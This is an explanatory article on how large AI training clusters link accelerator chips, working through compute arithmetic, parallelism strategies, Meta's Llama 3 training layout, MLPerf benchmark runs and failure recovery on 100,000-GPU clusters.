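# How AI supercomputers are built: linking accelerator chips for large training runs, and why this matters for governance and forecasting

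## Why training is spread over many chips, and how the chips exchange results

An AI supercomputer is a group of chips, often tens of thousands, connected by a network fast enough for all of them to work on one calculation. The chips are accelerators, processors designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The American company NVIDIA sells the best-known ones, its GPUs (graphics processing units). Google designs its own, the TPU, and the Chinese company Huawei makes the Ascend. Developers such as OpenAI, Google and Meta use these machines to train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A large training run can occupy the whole machine for months.

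The amount of arithmetic used to train a model depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. This matters to forecasters and governments because outsiders can often estimate all three, and some laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of arithmetic.

### One training step

A language model consists mostly of large matrices. The numbers in them are the model's parameters, or weights, and training means finding good values for them. The matrices are arranged in perhaps a hundred layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

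Training repeats one step, up to millions of times. In the forward pass, a batch of text goes through the model's layers in order, and the model produces a probability for every possible next token at each position. The loss is a single number computed by comparing these probabilities with the actual next tokens, and it is low when the predictions were good. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse to compute the gradient, an array with one number per parameter that shows how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Finally, a program called the optimizer updates the model by shifting each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the next step runs the updated model on another batch.

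The cost of all this is surprisingly easy to count. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, start from the forward pass, where each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. That makes 2 FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers). On the way back, each matrix multiplication turns into two of the same size. One gives the gradient for the weights, and the other gives the gradient for the layer's inputs, which the layer below needs before it can do its own part. That adds 4 FLOP, so:

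training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The rule leaves out some smaller operations, mainly part of the "attention" mechanism, which relates tokens to one another. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count.

A second rule gives what a machine can supply:

compute delivered = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

FLOP/s is a chip's speed in operations per second. Utilization is the share of the chip's advertised peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. It is always below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and even plain matrix multiplication runs below the peak. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of the 2025 online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* by Google DeepMind engineers, puts the usual ceiling at 80–85% of peak for NVIDIA's H100 and near 95% for TPUs.

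### How long one chip would take

Take the H100, the chip behind many of the large runs of 2023 and 2024. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for it in 16-bit arithmetic, but with an asterisk: the figure holds only for matrices in which a set pattern of entries is zero. For ordinary training the number is half that, about 9.9×10^14 FLOP/s. (Missing the asterisk is an easy way to get an estimate wrong by a factor of two.)

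A real training run gives a reasonable guide to utilization. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI, reports that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s over 72 days, using about 4×10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, those chips would have delivered 9.8×10^25 FLOP in that time, so utilization was about 41%. The 72 days are elapsed time, so this figure also reflects any stoppages.

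Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP). One H100 chip at 40% utilization does 4×10^14 useful operations a second, so it would need 5×10^10 seconds, or roughly 1,600 years, to do the same training. Even at 100% utilization, it would need 640 years. Finishing in 90 days at 40% utilization would take about 6,500 chips.

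Newer chips considerably reduce the number needed. NVIDIA rates its current Rubin GPU at 17.5×10^15 FLOP/s for training in 8-bit arithmetic, which trades some numerical precision for speed. Assuming utilization stayed at 40%, about 370 Rubins could complete the GPT-4-sized run in 90 days, and they would fit in just over five racks. But Epoch AI found in 2024 that the compute used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. Three years of growth at that rate would multiply the compute by 64, and on the same assumptions the run would need about 23,500 Rubins.

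Large models need many chips for their memory as well as to save time. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's dimensions, so this example uses a hypothetical model with 410 billion parameters. Trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that a well-known 2022 study found efficient, it would need 8.2 trillion tokens and, by the first rule, 2×10^25 FLOP. Its weights alone would take up 820 GB at two bytes each. Training also has to store the gradient and the optimizer's running records, and in a common arrangement the total comes to 16 bytes per parameter, or 6.6 TB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so it would take 82 of them to hold the model before any training text is loaded.

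### Three speeds of moving data

An accelerator has arithmetic units, the most important of which multiply matrices, and attached stacks of fast memory chips called high-bandwidth memory. The arithmetic units can only work on numbers fetched from that memory, so this is the first of the three places where data moves, and the fastest.

The second is the set of links to nearby accelerators. These links join accelerators into a scale-up domain, which is a server of eight chips for most H100 systems, a rack of 72 for Rubin, and a "superpod" of 9,600 for Google's TPU 8t (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026, *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*). The scale-out network, built from InfiniBand or Ethernet switches, joins these domains into a cluster.

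The table gives speeds per chip in terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second. The memory figures and NVIDIA's chip-to-chip figures come from the chips' makers. The H100's network speed follows from the server specifications that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use. The two TPU link speeds come from ITPro's *Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*.

| | H100 | Rubin | TPU 8t |
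|---|---|---|---|
| Memory per chip | 80 GB | 288 GB | 216 GB |
| Chip to memory | 3.35 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 6.5 TB/s |
| Chip to chip, scale-up domain | 0.9 TB/s | 3 TB/s | 2.4 TB/s |
| Scale-out network | 0.1 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.05 TB/s |

The NVIDIA link speeds count traffic in both directions, and the TPU's network figure may not, so the table is more reliable for comparing the tiers of one chip than for comparing manufacturers. For Rubin, speed falls by a factor of six or seven with each tier outward from the chip.

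How these speeds affect training depends on how much arithmetic a chip does for each byte it receives. To keep its arithmetic units busy, an H100 has to do about 300 operations for each byte from its memory, about 2,200 for each byte from another chip in the same server, and about 20,000 for each byte from the scale-out network. Chips can usually calculate and transfer data at the same time, so the slower of the two limits the speed of training. If the arithmetic takes longer, engineers call the work compute-bound, and utilization can be high. If the transfer takes longer, the work is communication-bound, and some of the chip's speed goes unused. Much of the engineering work in large training runs therefore goes into keeping the heaviest traffic on the fastest links.

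A link has a bandwidth, the amount of data it can carry per second, and a latency, the delay before any data arrives, however small the message.

### Four ways to divide the work

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue that there are only four basic ways to divide a training step. A single matrix multiplication can be split along its data or its weights, and any further division means giving different multiplications to different chips.

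Data parallelism splits each batch of training data among several complete copies of the model, called replicas. The replicas then combine their gradients so that they all make the same update. A replica may run on one chip or a large group of chips.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer's weight matrices across several chips, which work on the same tokens at the same time. Each chip produces only part of the layer's result, so the chips must combine their parts before the next stage of the calculation can begin. Because this happens in every layer, in both the forward and backward passes, engineers normally keep tensor parallelism inside the scale-up domain.

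Pipeline parallelism places successive layers of the model on different chips, and each chip passes its results to the next. If the whole batch moved through together, only one chip would be working at any moment, so engineers split it into smaller microbatches that follow one another through the chips. Some chips are usually still idle while the pipeline fills and empties.

Expert parallelism applies to models whose layers contain many sub-networks, called "experts", only a few of which process each token. Different chips hold different experts, and each token's data travels to the chips that hold the experts that will process it. This traffic pattern is called all-to-all, which Shainer, in *Gearing Up for the Gigawatt Data Center Age*, describes as an exchange in which every node trades data with every other.

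Large runs combine these methods, so their chip counts multiply. If each layer of the made-up model is split across 8 chips and the layers are spread over 12 pipeline stages, one replica uses 96 chips, enough to hold the model. Sixty-eight replicas use 6,528 chips, about what the 90-day run needs. The account of Llama 3 covers how much traffic each method causes in a real run.

### The all-reduce

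After the backward pass, each replica has a gradient computed from its own share of the text. Every replica needs the sum of all these gradients, because replicas that made different updates would end up with different weights. They get the sum through an operation called all-reduce, which adds up one array from each chip and gives every chip the total.

Suppose four chips hold arrays of four numbers each:

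| | Start | After the first half | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | **10**, –, –, – | 10, 6, 8, 12 |
| Chip B | 2, 0, 1, 5 | –, **6**, –, – | 10, 6, 8, 12 |
| Chip C | 4, 1, 0, 2 | –, –, **8**, – | 10, 6, 8, 12 |
| Chip D | 3, 3, 4, 1 | –, –, –, **12** | 10, 6, 8, 12 |

The better method gives each chip one position to add up. Chip A takes the first position. It receives 2, 4 and 3 from the other chips and adds its own 1 to get 10, while the others do the same for their positions. In the second half of the exchange, the chips send each other the finished sums, and A receives 6, 8 and 12. The more obvious method, in which every chip sends its whole array to every other, moves more data. Each chip would receive three arrays, or twelve numbers, and with a thousand chips it would receive 999 arrays.

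Chip A has now received three numbers in each half of the exchange, six in all, which is 1.5 times the size of the four-number array. With N chips, each handles 1/N of the array. It receives N − 1 pieces of that size in the first half, one from each other chip, and N − 1 finished pieces in the second. The total is 2(N − 1)/N times the array's size, which comes to 1.5 for four chips, 1.75 for eight and 1.998 for a thousand. More chips mean more pieces, but the pieces get proportionally smaller, so the total never reaches twice the array's size.

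Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that chips which pass on running sums cannot do better than this. For each position in the array, the chips must send at least N − 1 messages before any of them can have the full sum, and the other N − 1 chips must then receive it. Having the network switches do the adding avoids this limit and roughly halves what each chip must receive. NVIDIA sells InfiniBand switches with this function.

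For the made-up model, the chips exchange a large but manageable amount of data. Each chip handles 1/96 of the gradient, about 8.5 GB at two bytes per number, and so receives about 17 GB per update. An H100's network connection carries 50 GB a second in each direction, so this takes about a third of a second. A single chip handling the full gradient would need over half a minute.

The amount of data each chip exchanges stays flat as a cluster grows, but the delay can increase. In a common version of the all-reduce, the chips form a ring and pass partial sums to their neighbours. With N chips, this takes 2(N − 1) sequential steps, each of which adds latency.

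### What has to happen in order

Two things in training resist division. A layer cannot start on a token until the layer before has finished with it, and a step cannot start until the last update is complete, since it works on the parameters that the update produced. (Pipelines do not escape the first rule. They keep the chips busy with other tokens in the meantime.)

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assume a batch of 4 million tokens. At that size, the made-up model goes through its 8.2 trillion tokens in about 2 million updates, and finishing in 90 days allows 3.8 seconds per update. If the model has a hundred layers with two matrix multiplications each way, a microbatch must pass through some 400 multiplications in strict sequence within that time. This is comfortably achievable at present. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put the latency of an InfiniBand message at about 1 microsecond and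 that of an all-reduce among the eight chips of a server at about 10 microseconds, while a typical multiplication in the large runs of the time took 1,000 to 10,000 microseconds.

The natural way to speed up training further is to use larger batches. Doubling both the data per update and the number of chips could halve the number of updates needed. This works up to a point called the critical batch size. The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the update direction that would be best for all text, and larger batches make that estimate less noisy. Once the estimate is good, more text hardly changes the direction, so the extra chips barely shorten training.

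A formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018 describes how returns diminish as the batch grows. At the critical batch size, one update makes half the progress it would make with unlimited data. A batch four times as large makes 80% of that progress, so four times the work yields 1.6 times the progress. The critical size also rises during training, apparently because the model's errors get smaller and it takes more text to determine their direction.

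If the batch cannot grow, adding replicas gives each one less text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that an H100 stays compute-bound only if its replica processes at least about 300 tokens each time it fetches the weights from memory. A batch of 4 million tokens reaches that minimum at about 13,000 replicas, or 1.3 million chips for the made-up model. In practice, it reaches the minimum well before that, because a pipeline splits each replica's share into microbatches and fetches the weights again for each one.

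## Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs: dividing one model four ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and, unlike OpenAI with GPT-4, published a detailed account of the training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) describes the size of the run, the machine and how Meta divided the work. *Scaling Llama 3 Training with Efficient Parallelism Strategies* (Chu, Xie and colleagues, 2025), by Meta engineers, explains why they divided it that way.

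Production runs can now span hundreds of thousands of GPUs, far more than Llama 3 used, according to NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* (June 2026). But the three-way and four-way combinations of parallelism methods that Meta used are still among the most common, according to the survey *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026).

### Compute, duration and the length of one step

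The model has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's figure. Each of the 16,384 H100s did about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so the whole machine did 6.6×10^18 a second. At that speed, the run would take 5.8 million seconds, or 67 days.

This is a lower bound. Meta reports that training made progress for more than 90% of the elapsed time, so stoppages could have added as much as a week, which is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 72 days. But Meta also ran part of the training on 8,192 GPUs, which would have taken longer, and Chu and colleagues describe the training as taking "several months".

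Meta started with batches of 4 million tokens for stability, soon doubled them, and doubled them again to 16 million after 2.87 trillion tokens. It therefore processed more than 80% of the text in the largest batches, each with 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, one of these batches needs 4.1×10^19 FLOP, so an update took about 6.2 seconds. Attention, which the rule leaves out, adds a few per cent. The whole run needed roughly 1.1 million updates.

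The 6.2 seconds are useful to keep in mind, because they show whether a given amount of traffic is large or small.

### How the model sat on the machine

Each of Meta's servers held eight H100s, connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's fast short-range links. A rack held two servers, and 192 racks formed a pod of 3,072 GPUs. Within a pod, every GPU could use its full network connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second at once. The cluster had eight pods, and the Llama run used two thirds of its GPUs. The connections between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate at full speed.

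For most of the training Meta combined three kinds of parallelism:

8 (tensor) × 16 (pipeline) × 128 (data) = 16,384 GPUs

The eight GPUs in each server split every matrix among themselves. Sixteen servers divided up the layers, so one complete replica of the model took 128 GPUs. The 16,384 GPUs held 128 replicas, and each replica processed 16 of the 2,048 sequences in a batch.

The first server in a replica converts each token of a sequence into a list of 16,384 numbers. The second server's eight GPUs compute layer 1 together and pass the result to the third server for layer 2. After the sixteenth server, the sequence returns to the first for layer 16. It makes eight rounds in all before the model outputs its predictions. The backward pass follows the same path in reverse. When all 16 sequences have gone through, the replica adds its gradient to those of the other 127.

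### Data parallelism and sharded storage

Each GPU handled 1/128 of the model, or 3.16 billion parameters. In plain data parallelism, it would store everything needed to train them: 2 bytes per parameter for the weight, 4 for the gradient, and usually 12 for the optimizer (a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages). That adds up to 57 GB of the H100's 80 GB, and the remaining memory must hold the intermediate results of the forward pass, which the backward pass uses.

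Most of this storage is duplication. The same slice of the model exists in all 128 replicas, so 128 GPUs would keep identical optimizer records and compute identical updates. Sharded storage avoids this by interrupting the all-reduce halfway, when each GPU has the finished gradient sum for 1/128 of the slice. Each GPU runs the optimizer on only that part, so it needs optimizer records for only that part. In the second half of the exchange, the GPUs send each other updated weights instead of summed gradients. This cuts the optimizer's memory use from 38 GB per GPU to 0.3 GB, and the exchange carries no more data than an ordinary all-reduce.

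Engineers call this method ZeRO (Zero Redundancy Optimizer) or fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP). It has three levels. ZeRO-1 shards the optimizer records, ZeRO-2 also shards the gradients, and ZeRO-3 shards the weights too. With ZeRO-3, GPUs must collect a layer's weights from one another whenever they use that layer.

Meta went no further than ZeRO-2. Chu and colleagues considered using ZeRO-3 and dropping the pipeline. Each server would then have been its own replica, with a single sequence to process. In the forward pass, a GPU would have done about 8,200 operations for each byte of weights that arrived over the network. An H100 needs about 20,000 to stay busy, so the GPUs would have left much of their speed unused.

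In the arrangement Meta chose, each GPU receives 12.6 GB of gradients in the first half of the exchange, at four bytes per number, and 6.3 GB of weights in the second half, at two bytes per number. At 50 GB a second, the two transfers take 0.38 seconds, about 6% of a step. Most of the exchange doesn't lengthen the step, because the GPUs exchange one layer's gradients while they are still computing another's. They have to wait only for the first collection of weights and the last exchange of gradients.

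(The four bytes are deliberate. The result of adding rounded numbers depends slightly on the order of addition, and dividing the work changes that order. Two-byte numbers round so coarsely that the differences can affect training. To tell such rounding effects from programming errors, Meta's engineers rebuilt an undivided version of the calculation that added in the same order as the divided one, then checked that the two agreed to the last bit.)

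The limited bandwidth between pods matters little for this traffic. A pod has room for 24 replicas. If the exchange runs in a ring that passes through every replica in one pod before moving to the next, only one transfer in 24 leaves the pod, while the links between pods could carry one in seven.

### Tensor parallelism and the edge of the server

Tensor parallelism produces far more traffic. A layer has two main parts, attention and a feed-forward network, and the eight GPUs have to exchange data before and after each. That makes four exchanges per layer in the forward pass, and four more in the backward pass if it mirrors the forward pass.

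Each exchange involves the layer's results for a whole sequence, which has 8,192 tokens with 16,384 numbers each. At two bytes per number, this is 268 MB. Each GPU already has an eighth of it and receives the other 235 MB. With eight exchanges per layer for each sequence, a GPU that handles eight layers and 16 sequences receives 240 GB per update, nearly 13 times the data-parallel traffic.

NVLink carries 450 GB a second in each direction on an H100, so the tensor-parallel exchanges take at least 0.53 seconds per step. Over the 50 GB/s network, they would take 4.8 seconds. Almost none of this time can overlap with other work, because the next matrix multiplication needs the result. Each step would therefore take about 10.5 seconds instead of 6.2, and the run would take 113 days instead of 67. The actual slowdown would be larger, because the exchanges would have to share the network with other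 traffic.

### The idle time in a pipeline

Pipeline parallelism moves little data but leaves GPUs waiting. Take a pipeline with p stages and m microbatches, and let each stage need one unit of time per microbatch. The last stage waits p − 1 units for its first microbatch and then works for m units. The other stages lose the same amount of time, partly before their first microbatch and partly after their last. Therefore:

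idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

Llama 3 had 16 stages, and each of a replica's 16 sequences was one microbatch. The formula shows that the GPUs would have been idle for 15/31 of the time, or 48%.

Meta reduced this by interleaving the layers. The simple way to fill a pipeline is to give the first server layers 1 to 8, the second layers 9 to 16, and so on. Meta instead gave each server single layers from eight different places in the model, which is why the sequence described above goes round the servers eight times. A microbatch now stays an eighth as long at each server before it moves on, and the last server gets its first work after 15 eighths of a unit rather than 15 whole ones. With v visits per server, the formula becomes:

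idle share = (p − 1) / (p − 1 + v × m)

For Llama 3, idle time is 15/143 of total time, or 10.5%. Chu and colleagues instead divide idle time by working time, which gives 15/128, or 11.7%, and they report 12% from the real system.

The drawback is that there are eight times as many handovers. If each GPU passes on its own eighth of a sequence's results, it receives about 34 MB per handover, or 8.6 GB per update, which takes 0.17 seconds on the network. With as few microbatches as Llama 3 had, the GPUs cannot overlap these transfers with other work.

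The stages also have to take equally long, because the others wait for the slowest. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so the first and last servers hold large tables that the others do not. Meta had planned 128 layers and removed one from each end to make room. In a test on a smaller version of the model, this made training 6.5% faster and cut peak memory use by 5 GB. The freed memory let the GPUs keep their intermediate results instead of discarding and recomputing them in the backward pass, which raised the total speedup to 17.5%.

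The formula also accounts for most of the drop in each GPU's output when Meta doubled the number of GPUs. On 8,192 GPUs, there were 64 replicas, each with 32 sequences per batch, and the idle share was 5.5%. On 16,384 GPUs, twice as many replicas split the same batch of 16 million tokens, so each had only 16 sequences and the idle share rose to 10.5%. That rise should reduce each GPU's output by about 5%. The measured output fell by 7%, from 430 to 400 trillion operations a second.

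The limited batch also fixed the tensor-parallel group at eight GPUs. If Meta had split each matrix among only four, each replica would have had 64 GPUs. There would have been 256 replicas with eight sequences each, and the idle share would have risen to 19%. Splitting each matrix among sixteen GPUs would have spread it over two servers and sent the heaviest traffic onto the network. On smaller machines, smaller groups can be faster. In tests on about 2,000 GPUs, Chu and colleagues found that groups of four trained about 10% faster than groups of eight, though each GPU needed more memory.

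### Context parallelism for long texts

Near the end of the run, Meta trained the model on longer sequences, up to 131,072 tokens each, so it could handle long documents. This stage used about 800 billion tokens. The batch still held 16 million tokens, but now contained only 128 sequences, one for each replica. With a single microbatch in the pipeline, GPUs would have been idle 65% of the time even with interleaving.

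Context parallelism solved this by dividing each text among 16 groups of GPUs. The layout became 8 (tensor) × 16 (context) × 16 (pipeline) × 8 (data), which again totals 16,384 GPUs. Each of the eight replicas processed 16 sequences per batch, as before, and each GPU still handled 8,192 tokens of each sequence.

Attention makes it difficult to split a text across GPUs. Every token has a key and a value, and attention compares each token with the keys of earlier tokens and takes information from their values. A GPU that holds one part of a text therefore needs the keys and values of the other parts. In Llama 3 these are small, at 2,048 numbers per token compared with 16,384 for a layer's full result. Each GPU receives about 16 GB of keys, values and their gradients per update, which takes around 0.32 seconds on the network. With longer texts, the exchange takes less time relative to the arithmetic,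 because the traffic grows in proportion to the length while the arithmetic of attention grows with the square of the length.

Later tokens need more arithmetic because they have more predecessors. To balance the work, Meta cut each text into 32 chunks and gave one group the first and last, another the second and second-last, and so on.

This did not balance the work completely. A long training sequence often consists of several unrelated documents joined together, and Meta blocked attention between them, so a sequence of short documents takes much less computation than one long document of the same total length. When Chu and colleagues profiled the long-text stage on about 8,000 GPUs, the slowest GPU spent 1.44 times as long calculating as the fastest. Context-parallel exchanges held up the work for 7.6% of the elapsed time. About two thirds of that delay was spent waiting for the slowest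 GPU in the group, while the transfers themselves took only 2.6% of the elapsed time.

### Which traffic gets the fastest links

The table brings together the estimates for the four kinds of traffic. Each time assumes that the links run at their full rated speed.

| | GPUs in a group | What they exchange | Received per GPU per update | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 8 | Parts of each layer's result | 240 GB | 0.53 s (NVLink) |
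| Context (long texts only) | 16 | Keys and values | 16 GB | 0.32 s (network) |
| Pipeline | 16 | Finished layer results | 8.6 GB | 0.17 s (network) |
| Data | 128 | Gradients and weights | 19 GB | 0.38 s (network) |

Meta placed the groups on the machine in this order, with tensor-parallel GPUs closest together and data-parallel GPUs furthest apart. The order depends on how much data the GPUs exchange, how often they exchange it, and whether they can keep calculating in the meantime. Data parallelism moves more than twice as much data as the pipeline, but its GPUs exchange results only once per update and can calculate while they do so, so long distances slow them least. Context parallelism comes before the pipeline because all 16 GPUs in a group have to be ready at once, while a pipeline handover involves only two.

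Measurements at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, support this order (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment*). Spreading a group of GPUs over several blocks of racks slowed collectives such as the all-reduce by up to 17%, and transfers between two GPUs, the kind pipelines use, by up to 70%. In a test with 96 GPUs and a model without experts, placing pipeline neighbours close together made training 2.3% faster on average, while doing the same for data-parallel groups made it no faster. The gain grew with scale, and on a production run with more than 9,600 GPUs, software that matched the placement of the work to the network improved speed by 10.6%.

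### Where the rest of the speed went

Meta reports a utilization of 43% on 8,192 GPUs, 41% on 16,384, and 38% in the long-text stage. These figures describe the machine while it was training. Over the elapsed time, including stoppages, utilization was lower: 3.8×10^25 FLOP on 16,384 GPUs in 72 days comes to about 38%. (The 41% calculated earlier for the elapsed time came from Epoch AI's rounded figures.)

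The numbers above allow a rough account of the 6.2 seconds:

| | Seconds |
|---|---|
| The arithmetic, at the H100's peak speed | 2.5 |
| Extra time because matrix multiplication reaches 80–85% of peak at best | 0.5 |
| Idle time in the pipeline | 0.65 |
| Tensor-parallel exchanges | 0.5 |
| Everything else | 2 |

"Everything else" takes up a lot of time. It includes attention, which the 2.5 seconds don't cover. Dividing the work also makes each GPU's matrices smaller, and GPUs multiply small matrices less efficiently. Links rarely reach their rated speed, and some pipeline transfers hold up the work. Because the GPUs keep waiting for each other, one slow GPU can delay thousands. Meta also saw throughput vary by 1–2% over the day because the GPUs lowered their clock speed in the midday heat.

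So the network was a smaller obstacle than one might infer from the 41%. Even if every exchange between GPUs had been instantaneous, the arithmetic, the idle time and much of what is in the last row would have remained.

### The same model in 2026

Llama 3.1 405B is now a standard test case in MLPerf Training, a set of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons that measure how quickly a system can train a given model to a target accuracy. In the June 2026 round, Microsoft's cloud service Azure reached the target for Llama 3.1 405B in 7.07 minutes on 8,192 NVIDIA GPUs, the fastest result for this model.

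The machine differed from Meta's mainly in the size of its scale-up domain. NVLink connected 72 GPUs in a rack instead of eight in a server, and 64 GPUs were used in each of the 128 racks. NVLink and the network were both twice as fast as on Meta's H100s, so the ratio between their speeds was the same, but much more of the traffic could stay on NVLink.

*Azure Sets a New Performance Record for LLM Training Benchmark*, a post on Microsoft's technical blog by azinheidarshenas (2026), reports that one update took about 1.27 seconds and that communication between racks held up the work for only about 20 milliseconds of that, or 1.6%. The delay was short more because communication overlapped with calculation than because traffic was light. If each replica occupied one rack and the numbers took two bytes each, exchanging gradients and weights would take at least a quarter of a second, nearly all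 of it during calculation. The 1.6% also excludes the tensor- and context-parallel exchanges inside the racks, which do hold up the calculation. The post is inconsistent about pipeline traffic, placing it inside the rack in one passage and on the network in another.

Azure also measured step time at two cluster sizes and found almost no difference: 1.2734 seconds on 7,168 GPUs and 1.2712 on 8,192. That is a good result, but the test was easy because the cluster grew by only a seventh and the batch grew with it, keeping the work per GPU constant. When Meta doubled its GPUs, it kept the batch fixed, and each GPU's output fell by 7%. A developer that has reached the critical batch size is in the same position as Meta, adding GPUs without enlarging the batch.

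The benchmark is moving away from models like Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token. In the June MLCommons (2026) announcement, the working group's co-chair Shriya Rishab said that all the major new generative models of the past two years used only some of their parameters at a time. MLCommons added two such models in that round, and they also need expert parallelism.

Entries grew again in November 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1*, the largest came from NVIDIA, with 10,240 GPUs in 160 racks. Google used 8,192 of its TPUs to reach one pre-training target in 1.70 minutes, and reports 96% scaling efficiency, though only up to 4,096 chips. NVIDIA also entered its new Rubin GPUs for the first time, in a cluster of 1,024, and NVIDIA (2026) claims up to twice the performance of the previous generation.

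All these results come from very short runs. At 1.27 seconds per update, seven minutes allow about 330 updates, while Llama 3 needed more than a million. A test of that length shows how fast a machine can calculate and communicate when everything works. It reveals little about problems that arise over months, such as GPUs that gradually slow down, rounding errors that throw training off course, or changes to the batch size and text length that force engineers to rearrange the work. Most importantly, it usually ends before anything breaks. Meta's run had an unexpected interruption about once every three hours, and at the same rate per GPU, a seven-minute run on 8,192 GPUs would have only a 2% chance of being interrupted.

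## Meta's 100,000-GPU cluster: failures and recovery

Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3. Its engineers had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the settings, and the other 419 were unexpected. The run used 2,048 servers, and all of them stopped whenever one failed. Individual servers were fairly reliable, with 3.8 unexpected interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or about one per server every nine months.

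Meta has since tested training on about 98,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) calculate that a machine of this size would make progress only 44% of the time if it recovered from failures in the usual way. They describe a method that should raise this to 80%. Both figures depend heavily on how often the machine fails, and Meta's records give conflicting failure rates.

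### Why one failed part stops the run

Engineers call this kind of training synchronous, because all the GPUs move from one update to the next together. If one GPU fails, the all-reduce cannot produce a complete sum. The GPUs that exchange data with it wait, as do the GPUs that need their results, and within one step every GPU is waiting.

When one GPU fails, the others cannot simply carry on. NCCL, NVIDIA's software library for collectives, normally needs a complete list of the participating GPUs at the start, and if the list changes, the connections have to be set up again. With sharded storage, the failed GPU may also have held the only copy of its part of the optimizer's records. So every GPU goes back to the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, the optimizer's records and the position in the training text.

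First, though, engineers have to find the fault, which is hard because tens of thousands of healthy GPUs have stopped too. Meta's diagnostic software traces which GPUs are waiting for which others until it reaches the ones holding up the rest. In a test with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8% of the time. Slow GPUs need a different test, based on time spent in collectives. The slowest GPU spends the least time in them because it arrives last and doesn't have to wait for the others.

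### What breaks

Salpekar and colleagues also report on a recurring training job with about 32,000 GPUs. It had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, or one every two and a half hours for the whole job. Its effective training time, the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress, was 95–97%, compared with "higher than 90%" for Llama 3, which used half as many GPUs.

The table compares the causes of unexpected interruptions, with shares calculated from Meta's counts. The two lists use slightly different categories.

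| Cause | Llama 3 (419 interruptions) | 32,000-GPU job (678 interruptions) |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory (high-bandwidth memory) | 17% | 23% |
| Devices on the server's internal bus (PCIe) | not listed | 18% |
| Operating-system faults and reboots | not listed | 11% |
| Collectives that timed out | 2% | 9% |
| Faulty GPU | 35% | 7% |
| Software bugs | 13% | 7% |
| Server maintenance | 8% | 6% |
| Silent data corruption and other numerical errors | 1% | 5% |
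| Network switches and cables | 8% | 5% |
| Storage drives | 1% | 4% |
| Other | 15% | 3% |

The biggest change was in faulty GPUs, which caused about an eighth as many interruptions per server as in the Llama 3 run. Salpekar and colleagues attribute the drop to fixes for particular kinds of failure and the quick removal of malfunctioning GPUs. Memory is now the leading cause of interruptions, mainly because the other causes became less frequent. Its own rate per server fell slightly. Some of the newer problems didn't involve GPUs, such as a firmware bug that stopped storage drives from writing data.

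### One network in several buildings

A cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs does not fit in one of Meta's data-center buildings. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes the network that joins several nearby buildings. Switches connect racks into "AI zones" and zones into a building-wide network, and direct links connect every pair of buildings.

Distance adds delay, because messages pass through more switches and longer cables. Compared with a message between two GPUs in the same rack, latency is 7 times as high between racks in one zone, 15 times between zones and 30 times between buildings. The links between zones and between buildings also have only 1/2.8 of the capacity that all GPUs would need to communicate at full speed. This is still a good deal better than the one seventh available to Llama 3. (Runs over distant sites face much longer delays.)

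Meta therefore keeps each replica of the model inside one zone or building, so that only the gradients exchanged between replicas have to travel to another building. This division also helps with recovering from failures.

### How often to save

A checkpoint limits how much work a failure destroys, but writing one can hold up training. Let *w* be the length of the pause, *t* the time between checkpoints and *M* the average time between failures. The pauses take up *w/t* of the time. A failure strikes on average halfway between two checkpoints and destroys *t*/2 of work, so repeating that work takes up another *t*/2*M*. The total is smallest at

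t = √(2 × w × M)

and the loss is then √(2*w*/*M*). Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, use this old rule to estimate the effective training time of Meta's research jobs.

Suppose each checkpoint pauses training for 10 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is about eight minutes, and 4% of training time is lost. If failures come every 18 minutes, the best interval drops to two and a half minutes and the lost time rises to 14%, before counting restart time. To shorten the pause, GPUs can copy their state to the server's ordinary memory and resume work while the slower copy to permanent storage continues in the background.

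### Ten minutes to restart

At 98,000 GPUs, a restart took up to 10 minutes in Meta's experiments, even after a lot of work to shorten it. Meta could run only a few tests at this scale, so the figures for the individual stages of a restart are rough.

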